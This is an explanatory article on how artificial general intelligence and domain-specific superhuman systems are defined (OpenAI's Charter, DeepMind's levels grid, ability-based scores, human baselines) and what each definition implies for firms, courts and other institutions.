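# Artificial general intelligence and domain-specific superhuman decision systems: definitions and what they imply for institutions

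## What the terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the exact test. A domain-specific superhuman decision system, or domain system for short, matches or beats people across one bounded area of work, and its output determines or guides decisions there. People who forecast how AI will change firms, courts, professions and governments usually base their forecasts on one of these two kinds of system.

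Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that takes a position and returns a move. Its developers released Stockfish 19 in September 2026 and measured it at up to 44 points above version 18 on Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess. They say version 18 was already stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Stockfish does nothing besides chess, and version 19 prints an error message and shuts down if a user gives it a malformed chess position.

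Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a general model. Models of this kind draft contracts, write code and prove theorems from instructions in ordinary language. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 configurations of such models on 130 office tasks devised by healthcare and finance professionals. The average task would take a professional an estimated 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance. In one task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out today. In the 13 files, a data screen shows a share price in South African cents, but someone has entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. Opus 5.5 ranked first of the 30, passing 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts.

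An attempt passed only if it met every item on a list of typically around fifty. When Finley and colleagues required only nine-tenths of the items, the leading model passed about 60% of the time. But the list gives every item equal weight, so an attempt can pass under the looser rule while missing the one thing that mattered, such as holding back the reports.

Stockfish would not change a court or a firm, because neither depends on chess moves. But a program that predicted whether defendants would turn up for trial as well as Stockfish plays chess would bear directly on a judge's daily work. The general model can help at nearly every desk in the firm, but the firm still needs the person who notices the cents. Whether a system would change an institution seems to depend on several different properties, which the term "AGI" conflates.

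### The basic notions

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable end, such as choosing a chess move or reviewing one set of fund reports. A domain is a bounded family of tasks with shared inputs, goals and standards of success. Chess, hurricane forecasting and bail decisions are domains. Law as a whole is at most a loose domain, because drafting a lease and cross-examining a witness have little in common except that lawyers do both.

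Automating a whole occupation takes much more than automating individual tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of AI on paid digital work and found the tasks well specified and fairly self-contained. They concluded that high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions. One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, consists of real freelance projects. The best system completed 2.5% of them when the index first appeared and 15.8% by the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is fast progress, but even a score of 100% would not imply that whole professions could be automated, because the tasks leave out parts of the work.

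Performance is how well a system does a task. It means little without a human baseline, which specifies the people the system is compared with and the conditions they work under. For Stockfish, the baseline is the best player alive. For general intelligence, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system is superhuman if it does better than every individual in its baseline on the stated measure, so a program that is superhuman compared with one group can be mediocre compared with another.

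Generality, the hardest of these terms to define, is the breadth of tasks on which a system performs well or can learn to. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates, distinguishes four meanings of "general" in AGI. The most naive is that the system can solve all problems. Critics attack this version, but according to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed it as a goal. The most widely used meaning is that the system can solve every problem people can solve. Some theorists mean every problem that any computer could solve in principle. Others, including Wang, mean that the system can at least attempt any problem it can represent.

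Some psychologists think the whole idea is confused. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Pennachin and Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, concede much of this. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they observe that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation, and they infer that human intelligence "is not all that general". Although no system is good at everything, systems can still be compared by breadth. One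 that can write a contract and debug a program is broader than one that can only play chess. A broad system may also be far better than people at some abilities and far worse at others, a profile researchers often call "jagged".

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval, and it is separate from capability. Stockfish gives better chess advice than any human coach, but a person decides whether to follow it. The agents in the office test could work for up to six hours with nobody to consult, and most of them failed nearly every time.

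An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and organisations that determines who decides what. At a fund administration firm, internal rules determine who approves a report before a client sees it. In the medical profession, licensing law determines who may discharge a patient. In a criminal court, a judge rules on bail. A national weather agency is the only body that issues the official storm warning. In all of these, being good at a decision is different from having the authority to make it, so a junior accountant who spots a pricing error first still cannot release the reports.

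### Narrow and general

The founders of AI research wanted to build general-purpose thinking machines, but the ambitious early projects failed. According to Wang, the mainstream of the field then moved to solutions designed for particular domains during the 1970s and 1980s. This approach worked well enough that the chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that such successes frustrated some researchers, who felt that their colleagues were training computers to master single games and had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

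These researchers called everyone else's work "narrow AI". Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term AGI, recalled in a talk that he thought he had picked up "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil (Goertzel, 2007). Pennachin and Goertzel apply it to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving. When they wrote, a separate program handled each of these tasks, but a single general model now handles algebra and theorem-proving along with many other tasks.

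The contrast also implied a judgement of other researchers' work. Joanna Bryson, who was in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, described "AGI" to Scientific American as a pejorative. In Bryson's view, it arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, even though many narrow projects, including game-playing ones, later helped advance machine intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that narrow work contributed less to the general goal than most researchers believed. The word "narrow" therefore carried a low opinion of these systems as steps toward a thinking machine, which has no bearing on how much they might matter to a hospital or a court.

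### Two coinages

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was mainly worried about molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that assemble products atom by atom and can copy themselves. Gubrud expected this technology to set off an arms race, and added that advanced AI could lead to much the same dangers without it. The paper's definition of artificial general intelligence has three parts. The systems must be at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, they must be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and they must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence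 and planning a battle.

Gubrud then turns to institutions, arguing that people, more than materials or technology, set the scale of industrial and military production, and that they limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Even motivated people get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to be herded into senseless wars. In Gubrud's view, machines that can stand in for human brains would remove that limit. A state could then own a production system and an army that run themselves and that its leaders can order into action "without delay or resistance". Gubrud also predicts that wage labour and global markets will "evaporate" as organising principles, first through molecular manufacturing and still more through advanced AI, but writes that "we don't know" what would replace them.

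The argument depends almost entirely on the third of the definition's three parts, and especially on the phrase "essentially any phase", because an army that still needs people at one indispensable stage still contains people who can refuse. Parity with the brain in complexity and speed hardly matters, since a slower and simpler machine that could run the mine would have the same effect on the miners. The argument also depends on a fact outside the definition, that software can be copied in any number without twenty years of schooling for each copy. When Burnell and colleagues quote the definition in 2026, they omit the words "industrial or military". The omission may have been a slip, but those were the words that tied the term to particular institutions.

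Hardly anyone picked up the term in 1997. It was coined again, independently, in 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ slightly). Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". The problem with that title, as he later put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), was that "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense." He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but no one suggested anything better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

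The book, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, instead defines an AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. This definition includes no human baseline. A self-directing program with the range of a bright ten-year-old might well qualify, even if it were useless to a mining company. A fleet of machines that ran every mine and air base in a country, but took all its goals from a general staff, would meet Gubrud's definition and might fail the book's for lack of self-control. So within a decade, people had used the term both for machines that could replace people at work and for a certain kind of mind.

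A small research community formed around the second meaning. Wang records a workshop in 2006 with around 40 researchers, annual conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Companies then took up the term and mostly moved it back toward the first meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this description in a short overview of definitions in *AGI*. It also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among the developers that have said they intend to build AGI. Legg, by then at Google DeepMind, co-wrote Burnell's paper.

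In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, however, and according to Mitchell in Scientific American, the common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's working definition, for example, is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that run for months. It largely leaves out Gubrud's mines and aircraft, so it is not enough for a forecast about factories or armies. Wang notes that some researchers argue that AGI already exists, which is unsurprising given how many definitions are in use.

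Artificial superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A system that only matched competent adults across those domains would count as AGI on many definitions but be far from superintelligent. AGI also does not imply consciousness. Gubrud wrote that the systems in the 1997 paper did not have to be conscious. Goertzel avoided the older term "strong AI" partly because philosophers, following John Searle, used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Accountants replaced by software lose their jobs whether or not the software is conscious.

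A prediction that AGI will replace judges could rest on several assumptions. One is that a machine will rule more accurately on bail or sentencing, which would require only a domain-specific system. Another is that judging draws on so much ordinary knowledge of people that only a very broad system could do it. The prediction may also depend on the unstated assumption that a legislature will let a machine's ruling bind a defendant, which is not part of any definition above. Forecasts about firms, professions and agencies can be analyzed in the same way, by asking which part of the definition of AGI, if any, each one depends on.

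## AGI defined by performance against people

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a definition of AGI that compares a system's results with people's, regardless of how the system works. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the better-known definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the same document, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on the definition of AGI, whose wording has since appeared in contracts. OpenAI has not always used this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or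 autonomy. By 2026 the company was putting less weight on AGI altogether, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The words of the Charter

OpenAI gives no scale for "highly autonomous". Suppose a model wrote better legal briefs than any lawyer, but only when a lawyer asked for one and signed it. Few people would call it highly autonomous, so it would probably fall outside the definition, even though it would radically change how a law firm works. Autonomy also depends on permissions, so a model that met the definition could stop meeting it if a compliance office revoked its access to email.

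The Charter's definition uses "outperform" without a measure of performance or a specified group of people for comparison. A system could do better work than people, or the same work faster or more cheaply. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd interprets the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. That is a different test from being better at the work, because an employer also cares about price, insurance and whether clients want to deal with a person.

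"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 carers and builders earn $30,000 each, and 40 analysts and programmers earn $90,000 each. Software that outperforms all the analysts and programmers covers 40% of the workforce but two-thirds of the wages, so it is AGI only if "most" is measured by wages rather than by number of workers.

"Economically valuable work", taken literally, includes roofing and nursing. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since companies close divisions for many reasons. The phrase also seems to leave out unpaid activities such as raising children and voting. The standard it sets also changes with prices. Once software translates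 documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of the economy's value, and the work people still do makes up a larger one.

The plural "systems" may be the most important word in OpenAI's definition for a forecast about institutions. A thousand separate programs, each the best in the world at one trade, could together outperform humans at most paid work without any of them being general. OpenAI presumably did not have this in mind, but its wording describes an amount of work that enough domain-specific systems could do. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expected AI to have broad effects on society before AGI.

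The idea of measuring AI against paid work predates OpenAI. In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample jobs, taken from an American employment listing, included roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor.

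The test is easier than the Charter's in that a machine need only do a job acceptably, but it is harder in that Nilsson clearly includes physical work and counts whole jobs rather than separate tasks. Nilsson also wanted general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, and argued against using special-purpose programs to get there. Nilsson answered colleagues who might find this too difficult by asking, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" People do all those jobs, but no one person does them all, so the test compares a machine with an entire workforce.

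### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to replace a single threshold for AGI with a grid. They first posted their paper in November 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. After reviewing nine earlier definitions, they decided to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works internally or whether it is actually used in the economy. A general system doesn't have to perform physical tasks, but it does need what they call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.

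The grid's two axes are performance and generality. Generality includes only the tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance, and is divided into two columns, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
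| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

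The examples date from September 2023, and the 2025 revision left them in place, so they are no guide to current models. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. "Competent AGI" therefore means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, though the system may be far better on some. Morris and colleagues think this level fits most earlier conceptions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter fits Exceptional AGI better. Two people arguing about whether AGI has arrived could therefore be using definitions two levels apart without noticing.

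"Skilled" means having the relevant skill at all. The comparison group for writing English is everyone literate and fluent in English, an enormous and mostly unselected group, so a Competent writer of English is ordinary. The comparison group for heart surgery is tiny and has passed through years of selection, so a Competent heart surgeon is extremely good.

Even Morris and colleagues find it hard to follow their rule of comparing a system only with people who have the relevant skill. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but most people have little skill at drawing. Compared with professional illustrators, a program that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers might not have reached the median.

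Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people and a system divide the work:

- At level 0, people do everything.
- At level 1, AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, like a grammar checker.
- At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks.
- At level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms.
- At level 4, it is an expert that leads the work while people guide it.
- At level 5, it is an agent that acts entirely on its own.

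Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving examiner will want to test people in a car that can't drive itself.

On this account, a system at the 99th percentile on nearly everything is Exceptional AGI even if every firm in the world uses it only as a consultant. It would not meet the Charter's definition. Separating performance from autonomy is an improvement for anyone interested in institutions, because a hospital that takes advice from a machine is very different from one that a machine runs. Morris and colleagues do link their levels to social effects, and expect job displacement at the Expert AGI level, as more industries reach the point where machines can replace labour. But an industry that does only one kind of work could reach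 that point with a narrow system.

### Generality by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the two-column grid a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees. A forecast of a system's effects, they argue, has to take account of how general it is. Apart from a null value, G.0, for a system that can do nothing, they propose five grades:

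- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to close relatives.
- G.2: it masters a family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call for different abilities.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

They rate AlphaGo, the Go program, at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general models from before 2025, get G.3. On a separate autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5, Waymo gets A.4 and ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2, even though Waymo is the narrower system.

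The objection seems right, and the bottom of the scale is useful. The DeepMind grid would put Waymo in the same column as AlphaGo, even though driving is a job and playing Go mostly isn't. The scale is much less useful higher up, because G.3 covers everything from a system that handles a few domains to one that handles almost half of everything people do with their minds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools could do a lot that ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't, but both get the same grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also attach no human percentiles to their grades, so the grades depend on what counts as "successfully", whereas the DeepMind grid compares systems with skilled adults.

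### Which people, and under what conditions

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. Todd answered no to much the same question. Part of Todd's reasoning is that beating people picked at random isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists.

Google DeepMind has used both baselines. Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues, a group that includes Morris, chose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues would place a system on the distribution of human scores for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. But doctors make up less than 1% of adults, so a system could know more medicine than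 99% of the sample and still know less than nearly every doctor. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Their baseline suits a general comparison of minds, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the skilled-adult baseline.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit as a human baseline, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowdworkers. They propose measuring difficulty against the world's population. If a fraction p of humanity would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is L = −log_B(p). If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. They estimate B separately for each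 ability, so that a level means the same in reasoning as in knowledge.

Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from school tests and similar data, using what it has learned about age, schooling and language. The best versions of this method made small errors when predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup. That is encouraging, but it can't check the extrapolation from the sample to everyone else. The world's population is also an odd reference group for a firm or a court, since every accountant can read a balance sheet and few other people can.

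The way researchers report human baselines is often a bigger problem than their choice of people. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit for the people. Scoring 80% after glancing at each picture is a different baseline from scoring 80% after studying each one for ten minutes, and readers of the other 48 reports can't tell which they have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. Those are modest demands, and small samples remain a common problem.

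Small samples matter most for claims of superhuman performance, which depend on comparison with the best people. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built an unusually careful baseline for skill at choosing AI experiments. They recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience, paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first, and had at least two attempt each task under the same budgets as the models. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. The best of three people drawn at random from a field stands, on average, at its 75th percentile. Jaffe and Sherburn's recruits were not a random draw and had worked at places like OpenAI and Oxford, so the baseline is probably a good deal higher than that, but it is still some way below the best person in the world. Burnell and colleagues avoid using a sample's maximum because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

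Another problem is deciding which tools people may use in the comparison. The TasteVal experts had an AI to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This restriction isolates the skill being tested, but it also makes the experts unlike most working researchers in late 2026. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same tools, though they acknowledge that a memory test becomes a search test once anyone can look things up. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be driving. A reader commenting on Todd's essay called such comparisons arbitrary, because a mathematician with good software is far more capable than the same mathematician with a pencil.

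The choice of which tools people may use in the comparison is arbitrary if the question is who is cleverer, but much less so if an institution is choosing between two ways of getting something done. The natural comparison is then between the system and the institution's staff, working with the tools they already use. If those tools include the system itself, the system alone outperforms the staff only where their involvement makes the result worse. That is a much higher standard than the one most headlines use.

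The percentile scale does not cover a separate choice, whether to compare a system with one person or several. In an invented example, a diagnostic system errs in 9% of cases, the median clinician in 15%, a clinician at the 90th percentile in 8%, and a panel of three clinicians in 6%.

| Baseline | Errors per 1,000 cases | The system's 90 errors in comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median clinician | 150 | 60 fewer | at least Competent |
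| 90th-percentile clinician | 80 | 10 more | short of Expert |
| Panel of three | 60 | 30 more | worse than the panel; no level applies |

On the DeepMind grid this is a Competent narrow system. It is not superhuman, because at least a tenth of individual clinicians beat it. A country clinic with one average doctor would avoid 60 errors per thousand patients by following it. A teaching hospital that already sends every case to a panel would add 30. The two institutions could read the same evaluation, agree on every number in it, and rightly make opposite decisions. (The gap between 9% and 8% is also fragile. With a thousand cases on each side, chance alone could easily produce it.)

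All this assumes that the test resembles the job. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD in 2021, warned that tests for people were built to tell people apart. A bar exam doesn't check whether a candidate would notice a client crying, because the examiner can take that for granted. Ackerman, in *Abilities and skills*, also for the OECD, recommended comparing people and machines on domain knowledge and skills rather than on broad abilities such as intelligence, which narrows the gap between test and job but doesn't close it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that models with supposedly superhuman scores on question-answering leaderboards often fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input, though it predates the current models. The gap remains, and Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), counts the difference between clean tasks and messy work among the four biggest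 unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. One of the best attempts to measure the gap uses a real café, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Experts also sometimes disagree or are wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70%. They therefore disagree with the answer key on about three questions in ten, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong. When the key is itself expert opinion, its errors limit what the test can measure. If the key is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect system scores 95%, while a system that copies all of the key's mistakes scores 100%.

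Some decisions can be checked against a better standard, the facts established afterward. A biopsy settles whether a scan showed cancer, and court records show whether a defendant appeared. Even this evidence can be incomplete, since nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail would have appeared. For other decisions, no such facts emerge. No later event reveals that a four-year sentence should have been three. A system can match judges' sentences closely, but calling it better than judges requires deciding what makes a sentence better, which is a question about justice that no baseline study can settle.

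### Who picks the tasks

Comparing a system with a human baseline shows how well it does on one task. Deciding whether the system is AGI also requires a rule for combining results across tasks, which Morris and colleagues leave open. They don't list the tasks, and they hesitate to name the share a system must pass, although they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also don't decide whether some tasks, such as knowing when to ask for help, should be required.

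Suppose an invented system stands at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 17 tasks and at the 30th on the other 3.

- Under "all tasks", its weakest results decide. The 30th percentile falls short of Competent, so it is Emerging AGI.
- Under "most tasks", it reaches the 99th percentile on 17 of 20, or 85%, so it is Exceptional AGI.
- Under an average, it scores (17 × 99 + 3 × 30) ÷ 20 = 88.65. That makes it Competent AGI, just short of Expert.

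People do average percentiles, though the practice is statistically dubious. If "most" meant at least 90% of tasks, which Morris and colleagues give only as an example of such a rule, the system would drop back to Emerging.

If someone splits each of the 3 weak tasks into 8 smaller ones, the list grows to 41 tasks, and the system does well on 17 of them. That is fewer than half, so the "most" rule now rates the system Emerging too, and its average falls to about 59, even though the system hasn't changed. This illustrates the objection that the verdict depends on who chooses the tasks.

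Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the objection a mathematical form. Let μ be a set of weights on tasks, adding up to 1, and let Π(τ, A) be agent A's score on task τ within some fixed budget of time and computing power. For a finite list, the agent's generality is the weighted average

G(A) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A).

Majumdar also defines a stricter version, which is the highest score that the agent reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks by weight. The invented system's three verdicts are special cases of these two measures. The average is G(A) with equal weights. Setting δ to 0 gives "all tasks", and setting it to 0.15 gives the 99th percentile. None of them can be calculated without μ. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that leaves out the tasks and their weights is undefined rather than false.

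He also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can destroy a system's claim to be AGI. This is true of the invented system when δ is 0.15, because it passes with no margin and any extra weight on a weak task makes it fail. It is less of a concern for a system with a margin, since moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the share it passes by at most one percentage point. The choice of tasks therefore matters a lot when the lists differ greatly or the system is near the threshold, and not much otherwise.

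The people who pick the tasks often have a stake in the answer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues for scepticism about human-like "reasoning" or knowledge because those who claim to know the research best also profit most from the comparison. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares a definition from a company with such a stake to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but which outsiders have reason to check. Aguilera Briones also used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based definition, not under those based on psychological tests or learning. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration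 than a finding.

Morris and colleagues offer a partial answer: their ideal test would keep growing as critics added tasks. Anyone who found something that people can typically do and the system can't would have evidence against calling the system AGI. Eventually the remaining failures would be too obscure to matter, but someone would still have to decide which failures those are. In the fund reports that the office agents checked, a single currency error mattered more than dozens of correct items.

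A better reply is that, for practical purposes, the list already exists in the work people pay for, which was not chosen by an AI company trying to look good. If a system can produce expert-grade output across nearly all of that work, employers have a reason to use it, whether or not psychologists consider it intelligent. Todd argues that this threshold matters because a narrower AI remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the workforce.

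This is fairly convincing as a claim about labour markets. Someone still has to choose the weights, as the invented economy of carers and programmers showed, but there is less room to choose them to suit a conclusion. It works much less well for courts and governments, because a juror's daily fee does not measure what a fair verdict is worth, and voting has no price. As Todd grants, the threshold also does not mark the point at which society starts to change, since an AI that was superb at scientific research and useless at most other jobs could still be transformative.

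## AGI defined by abilities and by learning

Psychologists had to choose test tasks long before AI researchers did. They can't test a child on everything the child may one day need to do, so they test a few abilities that matter for many tasks, such as memory and reasoning. Two groups of researchers have adapted this method to AI. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new.

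### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to decide which abilities count. The theory grew out of a century of statistical work on test scores. When many people take many tests, scores on some of the tests rise and fall together, and psychologists treat each such group of tests as a sign of one underlying ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow ones such as scanning a maze at the bottom.

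Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from the theory and give each one 10 points, so a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve geometry and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
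| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise the novel draft a user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
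| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability's ten points are divided among several narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, working out a hidden rule from examples earns up to 4 points, and adapting to a rule that the examiner never states earns 1. GPT-5 scored 2 out of 4 on the first and 0 out of 1 on the second. The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may disagree.

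In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no current model has an official score. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

The theory describes how abilities vary among people, and AI systems may vary differently. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. In people, a single common factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks, it explained 90%. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers had begun to build specialised reasoning models. The 64% figure comes from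 only four models, so it is weak evidence. If the trend is real, employers can infer less than before about a model's other abilities from its skill at mathematics.

### An employee with no long-term memory

A system that gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, long-term memory storage, would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case to warn that their total can mislead, since such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

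*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the way of averaging instead. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, the general formula is

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean, and a strength in one ability fully makes up for a weakness in another. As p falls, weaknesses count for more. At 0 (strictly, as p approaches 0) the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. With the other nine abilities at 100%, the results are:

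| Long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 |

Suppose the system works at a fund administration firm. It knows accounting perfectly, but every morning it has forgotten which client wants figures in rand and which mistake its supervisor corrected the day before. The firm would soon dismiss a person who did this. The geometric mean of 0 is therefore a more accurate score than 90 for this kind of job, though 90 is more accurate for a translator who receives full instructions with each document.

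The geometric mean also gives odd results. Raising the memory score from 0% to 1% adds 63 points, though no employer would notice the difference. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 because neither could store new memories, even though GPT-5 was clearly much more useful.

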